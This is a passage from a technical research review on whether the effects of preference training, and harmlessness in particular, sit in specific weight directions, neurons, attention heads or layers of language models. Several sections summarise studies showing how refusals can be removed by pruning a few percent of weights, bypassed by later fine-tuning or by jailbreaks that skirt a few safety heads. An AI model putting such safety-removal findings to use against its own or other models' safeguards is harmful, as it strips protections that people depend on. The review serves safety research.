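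These many small changes may be consistent with studies of singular directions. Raina et al. (2025) report in *D-STEER* that a single direction dominates DPO's effect in the upper layers. A rank-1 update can change every weight in a matrix, so an effect spread across hundreds of thousands of neurons can still come from very few directions in the weights.

Some evidence suggests that the leading directions do affect behaviour. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, used DPO to train two adapters on tasks with checkable answers and split each one after its 16 largest singular directions. Those 16 directions alone produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the rest alone left the model close to its starting point. This doesn't establish whether toxicity would follow the same pattern, but researchers could test that by splitting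 each detoxified model's update the same way and scoring the model with each part alone on the 1,199 prompts.

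## Whether the most changed components are the ones that matter

Splitting a detoxified model's weight update in two and applying each half alone to the original model would show whether either half is enough to reduce toxicity. Separate experiments would be needed to test whether the tuned model needs that half, and whether training could have reached the same result by changing other weights. A large change can, for example, be enough to reduce toxicity without being necessary.

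### Removing, transplanting and restricting a change

A researcher can split an update ΔW into P + Q, where P is a selected part, such as the update's largest singular directions or all the changes in one layer, and Q is the rest.

| Test | Comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | W + Q against W + P + Q | Does the tuned model need P? |
| Transplant | W + P against W | Is P enough by itself? |
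| Restriction | Training from W with P's location frozen, against ordinary training | Could other weights do the job? |

Removing a component can fail to show that it matters if another component does the same job. For example, a model might refuse a request when either of two attention heads detects danger. Removing one head wouldn't stop the refusals, although transplanting either one would be enough to produce them. If the model refuses only when both heads detect danger, removing either one stops the refusals, but transplanting just one doesn't produce them.

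Attention produces such interactions routinely. If fine-tuning changes a query q by Δq and a key k by Δk, the new match score is

(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

The last term exists only when both changes are present, so transplanting the query change or the key change alone will leave it out.

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of both problems in models that control robots. It splits the reinforcement learning update to each matrix in one group of modules into the top four singular directions and the remainder. In one comparison, the full update to those modules raised the score from 75.6 to 84.8, the top four directions alone raised it to 84.0, and the remainder alone raised it to 81.2. The two parts separately gave 91% and 61% of the full gain, which add up to more than 100%, so neither figure is that part's share of the gain.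 In a different model, removing the top four directions from the update left performance below the original model's on five of six benchmarks, so the remaining directions did harm there unless the top ones were present.

Restricting which weights can be trained has a different weakness. It shows what training can do with other weights, which may differ from what ordinary training did. A failed run is also ambiguous, because there may have been too few trainable weights, or the learning rate may have been wrong for them.

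### Controls for size, rank and general damage

A larger part of an update usually has a larger effect, whatever it encodes, so a random control should match the part being tested in both norm and rank. Suppose an update has singular values 6, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The top direction has a squared norm of 36, and so do the other four together, but comparing them sets one direction against four. A random rank-1 change of norm 6 matches the top direction in both norm and rank. Its input and output vectors should come from the spaces the update already uses, because a direction drawn from the whole space may respond to inputs that rarely occur.

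The same issue arises with individual weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes models trained by an evolutionary method to judge what they know. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes recovered most of the improvement. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the largest 10% would contain 44% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared changes), so a fair comparison would apply the changes to a random 44% of the weights. The researchers also applied the changes smallest first and concluded that most of them made no meaningful difference. This is better evidence that the large changes mattered, because under the same assumption the smallest 90% would hold 56% of the energy.

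The remaining control is performance on unrelated tasks. A model that can no longer write coherently will also stop giving usable instructions for a crime, so researchers who remove part of an update and measure the attack success rate should also measure fluency, mathematical ability and willingness to answer harmless questions.

The result can also depend on how a component is removed. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a chess model did part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Before reinforcement learning, 48% of its moves were legal. Replacing the vectors with zeros cut this to 1%, but replacing them with one fixed vector, or with noise of matching size, left performance unchanged. The model did not use the vectors' contents, and it failed on zeros only because they were unlike any input from training. For weight changes, restoring the weights to their values before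 fine-tuning is less disruptive than setting them to zero, though it can still produce combinations of weights that no training run would.

### Transplanting the largest directions

The best evidence that the largest directions matter comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the top singular direction of each matrix's update and added it to the original model. This was nearly enough to match the fully trained model, reaching 99.17% of its accuracy on average. That figure overstates how much of the gain from training was recovered, because it includes accuracy the original model already had. If the original model scored 60 and the trained one 80, a score of 79.2 would be 99% of the trained model's accuracy but only 96% of the gain.

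Cai and colleagues also tested other directions one at a time. Those with smaller singular values performed worse, but several with larger values still improved reasoning substantially. So the top direction may be sufficient without being necessary.

Cai and colleagues also enlarged the top direction until its norm equalled that of the whole update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the same procedure using the Frobenius norm. Matching that norm multiplies the top singular value by the square root of the stable rank, so with a stable rank of 49, the transplanted direction would be seven times as strong as it was in the trained model. Cai and colleagues found the best results at about 0.7 of the full norm. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can produce the gain at a suitable strength, but not how much it contributed at its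 original strength.

The result also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights by ten to a hundred times as much in norm, and recovering their gains took many more directions. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports a similar contrast for on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. Keeping only the top 1% of directions (41 in a matrix 4,096 wide) and restoring the original norm recovered 120% and 115% of the gain on two mathematics tests. The same operation substantially damaged a model trained on example answers.

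The closest experiment for DPO is the one by Zhang and colleagues in which an adapter's 16 largest directions produced most of its visible effect. They trained one adapter mainly on problems that need a quick, shallow computation and another on problems that need several steps. They then combined the largest directions of each adapter with the remaining directions of the other. Each hybrid behaved most like the adapter that supplied its largest directions.

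However, the top part also has more energy, and the experimenters tested each part at its natural size. A hybrid would be expected to follow whichever part is larger. Scaling the remainder up to the norm of the top part would show whether it is weak because of its directions or only because it is small.

Zhang and colleagues also confined training itself to the top directions. The model learned something but fell short of the full solution, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Confining training to the remaining directions produced little visible gain. A finished model may thus get most of its behaviour from a few directions, even though training only those directions would not have been enough to learn it.

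### What activation patching can locate

Many claims about location come from studying activations instead of weights. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Originally, both runs used the same weights but different inputs. To study fine-tuning, researchers keep the input fixed and take the activations from the tuned model. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) calls this variant cross-model activation patching.

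Chaudhury used this variant to support the claim that alignment is localized. He measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers on 80 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Copying the tuned Llama model's activations into its base model shifted this difference towards the preferred answers, most strongly in the middle layers. Copying noise had almost no effect. When the two models' activations were mixed, the size of the shift varied gradually with the proportions.

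The tuned model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Chaudhury's text describes it as supervised, but the caption of the main chart calls it a DPO model. Meta's Llama assistants generally go through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the comparison can't isolate the preference stage.

Patching a layer's whole residual stream raises a more basic difficulty. If the patch covers every token, copying the tuned model's stream after layer 8 into the base model gives exactly the same output as building a hybrid:

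tuned layers 0 to 8, then base layers 9 to 15

A strong effect at layer 8 therefore concerns the combined weight changes in nine layers.

The reverse patch combines base layers at the bottom with tuned layers above. Chaudhury reports that this hardly changed the tuned model's preferences and infers that alignment information flows in one direction. The result could equally be due to redundancy, meaning that the changes in the lower layers are enough to shift the base model, but the tuned model doesn't need them because its upper layers have changed too.

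Patching after the last layer should reproduce the tuned model's preferences almost exactly, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding still come from the base model. Yet Chaudhury found little effect in the late layers. If the patches covered every token, the tuned model's preferences on these pairs must have been nearly the same as the base model's, and the middle-layer hybrids must have shifted further from the base model than the tuned model did. The reported effect at layer 9 averages about 160 in log-probability, which is sixteen times the difference needed to bring the DPO loss down to 0.31 when β is 0.1. A shift that large may come more from mismatched layers than from a transfer of aligned behaviour.

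Two supporting analyses are also weaker than they look. A sparse regression that predicted the effect from how far each layer's activations had moved kept only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient (−0.18), so larger movements went with smaller gains. Such regressions also tend to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the rest, and neighbouring layers usually have similar activations. In the second analysis, Chaudhury found that four singular directions of the tuned model's activations reproduced the whole effect at layer 9. This decomposes the activations, not the weight change, so it does not establish the weight change's rank.

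To find the weights responsible, one can transplant weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, replaced one attention head's or one neuron's weights in a base model with those from a version specialised in following instructions. They measured how much of an internal signal for instruction following this restored:

restored share = (signal after replacement − base signal) / (specialised signal − base signal)

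Sun and colleagues found candidate sources of the signal mainly in the shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed it, and later components turned it into text. An activation patch can therefore work best in a middle layer even though the decisive weights are in shallower layers. The study scored an internal state rather than the model's answers, and the specialised model did not come from preference training alone, so the results don't establish the same arrangement for harmlessness. Replacing components one at a time can also mislead when components are redundant or interact.

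*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) swaps in fine-tuned weights only while the model processes chosen tokens, such as a person's name in a question about a newly learned fact. The same method could test whether the weights changed by harmlessness training have their effect while the model reads the dangerous words in a request or when it starts its reply.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

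The most direct comparison of change and importance is *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama 2 (7 billion), on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. All the training was supervised.

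To measure change, the study compared each head's attention pattern before and after training and averaged the differences within each layer. It also tested how well one could read the right answer from each layer's activations. It did not measure the size of the weight changes, so it did not directly test whether a large ΔW matters.

To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The method runs the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one, for instance a review with the emotional words masked. It then estimates how much the task score would change if the corrupted signal passed along that edge:

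importance = | average of (gradient of the score at the receiving input) · (change in that input) |

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, so Li and colleagues checked it by actually replacing the signals. Corrupting the chosen edges hurt performance much more than corrupting the same number of random edges. Keeping only the components on the 400 highest-ranked edges preserved at least 90% of performance.

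Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a layer's attention change is only weakly related to its importance.

That conclusion is less surprising than it first seems, because the two measures capture different things. Edge attribution finds the components that the tuned model uses for the task, many of which the original model may have used in the same way. A head that has tracked emotional words since pretraining can be essential to sentiment classification without changing during fine-tuning. Explaining the effect of fine-tuning requires finding the components that account for the *difference* between the two models. *Specialist Mediators* describes a cross-model patching study that traced an improvement in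 tracking objects to a single step of a mechanism that already existed. Repeating Li and colleagues' comparison with patches between models would be a better test of whether change predicts importance.

Fine-tuning on one task often harmed performance on another, and the harm was greater when the two tasks depended on the same components. In one test, freezing the shared components while training on the first task recovered part of the lost performance on the second. This is good evidence that changes to the shared components caused some of the interference, although it doesn't show that those components had changed the most.

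### Why a good location need not be unique

This problem came up earlier in research on factual knowledge. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores activations from a clean run to find which ones recover the right answer. In one example, noise on the words "Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers used such results to choose which MLP layers to edit when changing a fact.

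Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing picks the right layer to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduced correctly, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a rank-1 edit to that layer's down matrix. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

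Average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried a version of editing designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped predict success in that version, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. Tracing may correctly show where information passes through the model, even though an edit elsewhere can override that information.

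Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same thing with a preference loss. They turned 817 questions that people often get wrong into pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with IPO, a relative of DPO. Probes had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the best at separating truth from falsehood. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made answers more truthful, while doing so at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

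This result became weaker evidence for the 16 heads when Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find. The trained edit did about as well as unrestricted training at the 16 heads, but it often did just as well at 16 random heads. They then tried editing 24 heads one at a time. At five of them, the edit was as effective as unrestricted training, though none had high probe accuracy. If that sample is typical, editing any one of roughly 200 heads in the model would be enough.

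A successful transplant is little evidence about location unless the same effort fails elsewhere in the model. An untrained random direction is too weak a control when the located change came from training. For a DPO update, a stronger control is to train an equally small adapter at a different location and compare the two.

Preference training works better at some locations in a model than at others. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) reports results from preference training with most layers frozen. The table gives win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two tests of open-ended requests. The first test's win rates include a correction for answer length.

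| Layers trained | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Top layer | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Top three | 4.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom layer | 14.9% | 24.8% |
| Bottom three | 16.4% | 25.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a similar experiment. The whole explanation may be that changing the bottom layers affects the input to every later layer, while changing the top layers affects only the end of the computation. All these runs used the same learning rate, and the experiment did not test adapters confined to the middle layers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference learning has to happen in the middle layers.

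Training only a small selection of neurons can even improve results. *Not Everything is All You Need* (2024) used a preliminary DPO run to choose neurons and then trained only those. Accuracy on a question-answering task was highest when training started with 10% of the neurons. The paper concludes that ordinary alignment training makes many redundant updates. If so, a finished ΔW contains some unnecessary changes, and the size of a change is a poor guide to how useful it is.

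### Ranking components by their effect

If size is unreliable, one can rank components by their effect instead. The gradient method in *Spectral Surgery* does this for singular directions. Tian and colleagues compared it with a control that strengthened and weakened the same number of directions by the same factors, but chose the directions at random.

Gradients are harder to interpret in a model that has finished training. Near a minimum of the loss, the average gradient for every direction approaches zero, including directions the model can't do without. Tian and colleagues take absolute values before combining examples, which prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. The result then measures how sensitive the model is to a direction, not whether the direction helps. To get the effect of removing direction i completely, one has to add up the gradient along the whole way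 from zero to its present size:

L(σᵢ) − L(0) = ∫₀^σᵢ uᵢᵀG(s)vᵢ ds

G(s) is the gradient with the singular value set to s. A negative result means the direction lowers the loss. Computing the result takes several gradient evaluations per direction. Alternatively, one can delete the direction and measure the loss.

Redundancy between layers can make both approaches fail. Tian and colleagues found that, in an adapter trained on example instructions, the leading output directions of the attention output matrices were very similar from layer to layer. If 30 layers all push the residual stream in the same direction, deleting that direction from one of them may have almost no effect. Treating the shared direction as a single component and removing it from every layer at once would make more sense.

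*Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (2024) learns a mask, a set of on-off switches that determine which whole layers keep their changes. The selected layers overlapped by nearly 90% across quite different alignment datasets, and freezing the unimportant layers improved performance overall. The high overlap suggests that a layer's importance depends mostly on the model, as the positions of changed weights also seem to. Researchers should therefore compare an importance map from one preference dataset with maps from others before calling a layer a harmlessness layer.

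Singular directions may also be the wrong units. SVD chooses perpendicular directions by size, and a behaviour need not line up with any one of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) instead chooses units by how they affect the model's output. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns and need not be perpendicular. A second network learns to predict which parts matter for each input. Training deletes the parts predicted not to matter, in the combinations most likely to change the output, and penalises any change. This discourages the second network from marking two interchangeable parts as unimportant when deleting both would change the output.

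So far Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to the complete weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, not to a weight difference. They used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), an independent paper that proposes rival methods, tested whether deleting selected parts changed the intended internal features more than others. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the edits were typically no more selective than deleting the same number of random parts. It is unknown whether such a method could separate refusals from tone in a preference update.

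### A decisive test for preference adapters

A convincing experiment would train several DPO adapters from one supervised checkpoint, each with a different seed, using pairs that people had labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The experimenters would rank each adapter's directions by singular value, by size weighted for the inputs they receive, and by measured effect on refusals. They would choose the rankings on one set of prompts and test them on another.

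They would then remove and transplant the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on directions, each time comparing the results with those for random parts of equal norm and rank. If size is a good guide to importance, removing the top directions should raise the attack success rate much more than removing the random parts. If removing the top directions has little effect but transplanting them works, the update is probably redundant. They would also test ordinary helpfulness, needless refusals and mathematics to check whether an edit had affected harmlessness in particular or merely damaged the model.

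For the restriction test, they could train again and, after every step, delete whatever the update had added along the top k output directions Uₖ:

ΔW ← (I − UₖUₖᵀ)ΔW

Output directions are the better choice here because an adapter's input directions depend heavily on its random starting values. A control run would block k random directions instead. If the model learned to refuse just as well with the original directions blocked, those directions would be replaceable, even if the original fine-tuned model relied on them.

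No published study appears to have run all of this for helpfulness or harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues come closest, since they used DPO and ran versions of all three tests, but their tasks had checkable answers and they did not equalise the norms of the two parts. Splitting Liang and colleagues' preference vectors by singular value would be a good first step that needs little additional compute, because the training is already done.

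## Whether harmlessness has parameters of its own

If harmlessness depended on a small set of weights that did little else, a developer could freeze or monitor those weights and leave the rest of the model free to change. In 2024, several research groups reported singular directions, scattered weights, neurons and attention heads as candidates. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that affect only safety and found none. Because their experiments differed from the earlier ones, both sets of measurements can be right.

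### What selectivity requires

General damage can also stop a model from refusing, so a rise in harmful compliance after an edit proves little on its own. A located part counts as selective only if editing it changes harmful compliance more than it changes helpfulness, fluency and needless refusals, and more than editing a random part of equal size does.

These measures use different units, so changes are easier to compare as shares of what the model could gain or lose. Suppose preference training cut the attack success rate from 80% to 5%, and removing the located part raises it to 65%. Removal has undone 60 of the 75 points, or 80% of training's effect. If removing a random part of equal size undoes only 4%, and the model still handles ordinary requests almost as well as before, the located part is selective. If the score on ordinary requests halves, general damage could explain the higher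 attack success rate.

Needless refusals help show whether a part of a model recognises danger or controls refusal in general. XSTest, a common benchmark, includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. If a model often refuses these requests, and removing a part makes it answer both them and harmful ones, that part probably controls refusal in general.

A random part of an update is equal in size to the chosen part if it has the same norm and rank. Random neurons should be about as active on the test prompts as the chosen ones, because switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing. The neuron studies below match the number of neurons, and some also match their layer or type of matrix, but none reports matching their activity.

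### Directions that respond to harmful inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, made the most direct case from the weight difference. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with some text to perform it on, and the combination determines whether the input is unsafe. In their English analogy, a request to design a bomb is unsafe, but a request to design a cycle or for the history of bombs is harmless. After the models had learned to follow instructions, the researchers trained them to answer every unsafe input with a single "null" token, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

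They then decomposed ΔW for the first matrix of the MLP and calculated

σᵢ(vᵢᵀa)

for each direction, where a is the matrix's input scaled to length 1. Unsafe inputs gave large values along a few top directions, while safe inputs gave values close to zero. The contrast was sharper after DPO than after supervised training. Jailbreaks that had succeeded gave values about as small as safe inputs did, so the model may have answered them because the update hardly reacted to them.

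Jain and colleagues also added ΔW to the original weights at different strengths. At higher strengths, the model separated unsafe inputs from safe ones more clearly. Adding more than the full supervised update made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This experiment tests the causal effect of the whole change to a matrix, not of its largest directions.

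The artificial data, which was less varied than real harmlessness pairs, made a selective update likely. The models could already handle safe inputs, so those examples should have produced little gradient, while every unsafe example trained the model towards the same token. Such similar gradients add up to one large singular direction, as they do with a planted backdoor.

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 500 safe and unsafe instructions and got similar results. However, they compared pretrained models with finished chat models, so the differences include the effects of supervised training as well as preference training.

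Jain and colleagues also found that the output directions of ΔW lie mostly outside the space that the original matrix can write to. Some of this follows from the shape of the matrix. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the up matrix's outputs span at most 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, so a random output direction would on average have at least 71% of its squared length outside that space. The comparison with their baseline, a model trained further on ordinary instructions, is more informative. The directions from safety training lay further outside the space than the baseline's did.

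### Small sets of weights and neurons

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the finished weights of two Llama 2 chat models instead of the weight difference. They estimated how much each part contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers, then selected the parts that mattered mainly for refusals. These made up about 3% of the individual weights or 2.5% of the directions in each matrix. After they were removed, the smaller model complied with most harmful requests, while its average score on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. The larger model gave similar results.

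A score of 0.5 is only modestly better than guessing, which would average about 0.38 because three of the tests offer two choices and three usually offer four. A fall from 0.58 to 0.5 therefore eliminates two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. In the best case, removing a few directions left the average at 0.58 and raised compliance to 71%, which is good evidence of some selectivity. But Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so the 71% could include nonsense.

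When they instead removed the parts with the highest safety scores, without first setting aside those that also mattered for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The weights most important for refusals were thus also important for almost everything else. Freezing the safety-critical weights did not protect refusals for long. After further training on 100 ordinary instructions, a model with two thirds of its weights frozen complied with 89% of harmful requests, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Fine-tuning had apparently bypassed the original mechanism.

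Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, come closer to isolating preference training. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) supervised training and then DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. During DPO, they trained only a scaling factor for each MLP activation, so every neuron kept its original input and output vectors. They ranked the neurons by how much DPO had changed their activations, then copied the DPO model's activations for the top 20,000 (3% to 6% of all MLP neurons) into the supervised model as it generated text.

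The paper says that the transplant restored over 90% of DPO's safety performance. That figure appears to be the ratio of two safety scores, on a scale where zero has no special meaning. The transplant reproduced 102% of DPO's *improvement* in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma on one test, and 71% to 82% on a harder one. It hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues selected the neurons whose activations had changed most. Random neurons from the same layers had no effect, but their activations had changed less. The experiment therefore supports the idea that large activation changes matter. It doesn't show that the selected neurons would matter more than others whose activations had changed by the same amount.

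Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on helpfulness pairs and applied the same ranking. About 15,000 of the top 20,000 neurons were the same for both goals, compared with about 1,100 expected by chance in Llama 2. Rankings for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar. When the researchers replaced the shared neurons' activations in the harmlessness model with those from the helpfulness model, it became more helpful and less safe. The reverse replacement made the helpfulness model safer and less helpful. Both goals seem to depend on many of the same neurons, but at different activation strengths, which would explain some of the conflict between them.

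### Heads and layers

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that a single attention head can strongly affect refusals, and that models fine-tuned from the same base model share some of these heads. The overlap suggests that pretraining had already shaped the heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also finds safety concentrated in a few heads and treats this as a weakness, because a jailbreak that bypasses those heads can succeed.

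*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that a few consecutive middle layers distinguish malicious requests from normal ones. Freezing these layers during later fine-tuning largely preserved refusals. This contrasts with Wei and colleagues' result, but they froze scattered weights rather than whole layers, which is quite a different restriction.

### Looking for a safety subspace

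Ponkshe and colleagues tested an assumption behind several defences, that the largest directions of an alignment update contain safety information that one can protect separately. They subtracted five base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from their released assistants. From each matrix of the difference they took the top k output vectors, U_k, and built a projection:

P = U_kU_kᵀ

Multiplying an update by P keeps only what it writes along those k directions. They then trained each assistant further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the projected part of the new update:

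W = W_assistant + P ΔW_new

If the top directions held safety information, they should matter for the harmful update but not the mathematical one. For comparison, Ponkshe and colleagues also tested k directions chosen at random from the alignment update and k directions from a random matrix. All three sets kept about the same share of the new update's energy, which makes this a better control than most.

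The table averages the results for the five models. It gives the share of each full update's effect that remained, measured by accuracy on grade-school mathematics and by a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The random directions here come from the alignment update.

| Directions kept | Mathematics, top | Mathematics, random | Harmfulness, top | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 29% | 19% | 37% | 17% |
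| Half | 47% | 33% | 54% | 32% |

The top directions carried more of both effects, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy, than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any update along these directions has a strong influence, whether useful or harmful. The average advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness, at about 20 points, than for mathematics, at 10 to 14. That difference is uncertain because the mathematics gains were small and the paper rounds accuracy to two decimals. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the full update raised accuracy only from 0.74 to 0.81. The results therefore rule out a subspace among the top directions that affects only safety, but not one that affects safety somewhat more than mathematics.

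In a second test, they mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data and removed the top directions from the resulting update. This reduced mathematics accuracy faster than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. A defence that blocked the top directions would therefore have lost more usefulness than one that blocked random directions, without any extra safety. These results come from the paper's charts, since the accompanying tables appear to give scores for keeping the directions instead of removing them.

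A third test compared the main directions of the updates. The alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most. In the released assistants, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Ponkshe and colleagues regard this as evidence against a shared safety subspace. But the useful and harmful updates started from the same assistant and used the same training settings, which could make them similar regardless of the training data.

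The main results held for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for safety with DPO. In two Qwen models, the projections left general knowledge almost unchanged and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so neither general damage nor needless refusal can explain those results.

Jain and colleagues asked which *inputs* activate a safety update, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked what later training can do along its *output* directions. An update could respond mainly to harmful requests and still produce output along directions that other behaviours also use. Neither group removed the top directions from a safety update and counted refusals.

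Their findings about activations are compatible for a similar reason. Jain and colleagues found separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs, while Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts share their main activation directions. Two groups of points can both vary mainly from left to right and still be separated by a horizontal line if one group lies slightly above the other.

### Newer work on safety neurons

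Research in 2026 has mostly returned to neurons, with better controls than before. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies neurons active on harmful prompts in a given language and excludes those also active on ordinary text. Switching off the remaining neurons raised the average attack success rate of Qwen3-8B by about 26%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons barely changed it. *Safety Kernel* (2026) uses random neurons that match the chosen ones in number and matrix type, and these also leave the attack success rate close to its original level.

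*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that training the identified neurons improved safety more than training an equal share of random neurons from the same layers. The trained model still answered 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so it had not simply learned to refuse more.

These experiments show that some neurons matter far more for refusals than randomly chosen ones. The masking tests use models that have already finished training, so they can't show whether preference training changed those neurons or only used them. The table applies the selectivity standard to the main studies.

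| Study | Model | Training | How the part was found | Test | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Small artificial-language models, Llama | Supervised, DPO, unlearning | Largest directions of ΔW | Response to inputs, scaling all of ΔW | Safe inputs | Selective response, but no test of single directions |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 chat | Released model | Importance for refusals but not ordinary answers | Removal | Other ways of choosing parts | Partly selective, needless refusals untested |
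| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma | DPO | Largest activation changes | Transplant | Random neurons in the same layers | Strong effect, but shared with helpfulness |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Five Llama and Qwen models | Released models, one DPO model | Largest directions of ΔW | Restricting later updates | Random directions with equal energy | Affects useful and harmful learning |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Qwen3-8B | Released model | Activity on harmful but not ordinary text | Removal | Equal number of random neurons | Beats random |
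| *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* | Qwen vision-language model | Safety training of chosen neurons | Neuron scores | Removal, restricted training | Random neurons, in the same layers for training | Beats random, few needless refusals |

None of these studies fully meets the standard for showing a change made by preference training. Chen and colleagues' training method comes closest, but their comparison with helpfulness is evidence against the existence of neurons that serve only harmlessness. Paul's adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences don't settle the question either, because a recognisable pattern in the weights need not cause the behaviour.

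### Agreement across datasets and models

If harmlessness had its own parameters, a method for locating them should find the same ones from different sets of harmful requests. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this for four published methods, including Wei and colleagues' and the neuron method from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Li, Su and colleagues ran each method on ten datasets to get one region per dataset, then measured overlap as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one.

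Results for individual weights and neurons ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. A method that marks the largest entries of a safety adapter's factors scored 0.39 in Llama 3 and 0.01 in Mistral. Many different factors can produce the same update, which may explain some of the disagreement for this method. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the safety layers in any of the four models they tried.

They interpret the low figures as evidence that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset, but the overlap of ten regions can be low even when the regions are very similar. Suppose each region contains a random 95% of a common core, and its other 5% is unique to it. Any two regions would have an overlap of 0.82, but all ten would have an overlap of only 0.40. Ten random regions would have almost no overlap, so the methods find something stable, although it may not be specific to safety.

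Li and colleagues' results suggest that much of the overlap is not specific to harmlessness. When they removed the components that also mattered for ordinary requests, the overlap for Zhao and colleagues' neurons in Llama 2 fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The overlap would have stayed about the same if ordinary requests had relied equally on the stable and unstable components, so the components that kept reappearing were disproportionately ones that ordinary requests also need. Chen and colleagues' neurons overlapped by more than 95% across random seeds, but all those runs used the same data.

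*Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* seems to offer only weak evidence against harmlessness having parameters of its own. It found that the weight matrices important for different datasets overlapped by nearly 90%, but it counted three quarters of the model's matrices as important, so two random selections would already share 75% of their members. The datasets also contained general example answers instead of harmlessness preferences, and the important matrices differed between Llama 2 and Mistral.

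Studies also disagree on which type of component contains safety neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes that some earlier work locates them in the MLPs and other work in the attention layers. Studies agree more about depth. *Tripwire* (2026) finds few safety neurons in the early layers of three models and most in the middle or upper layers. Their number peaks at layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models and at layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5. The patching effects Chaudhury reported also peaked in the middle layers, though they are weaker evidence.

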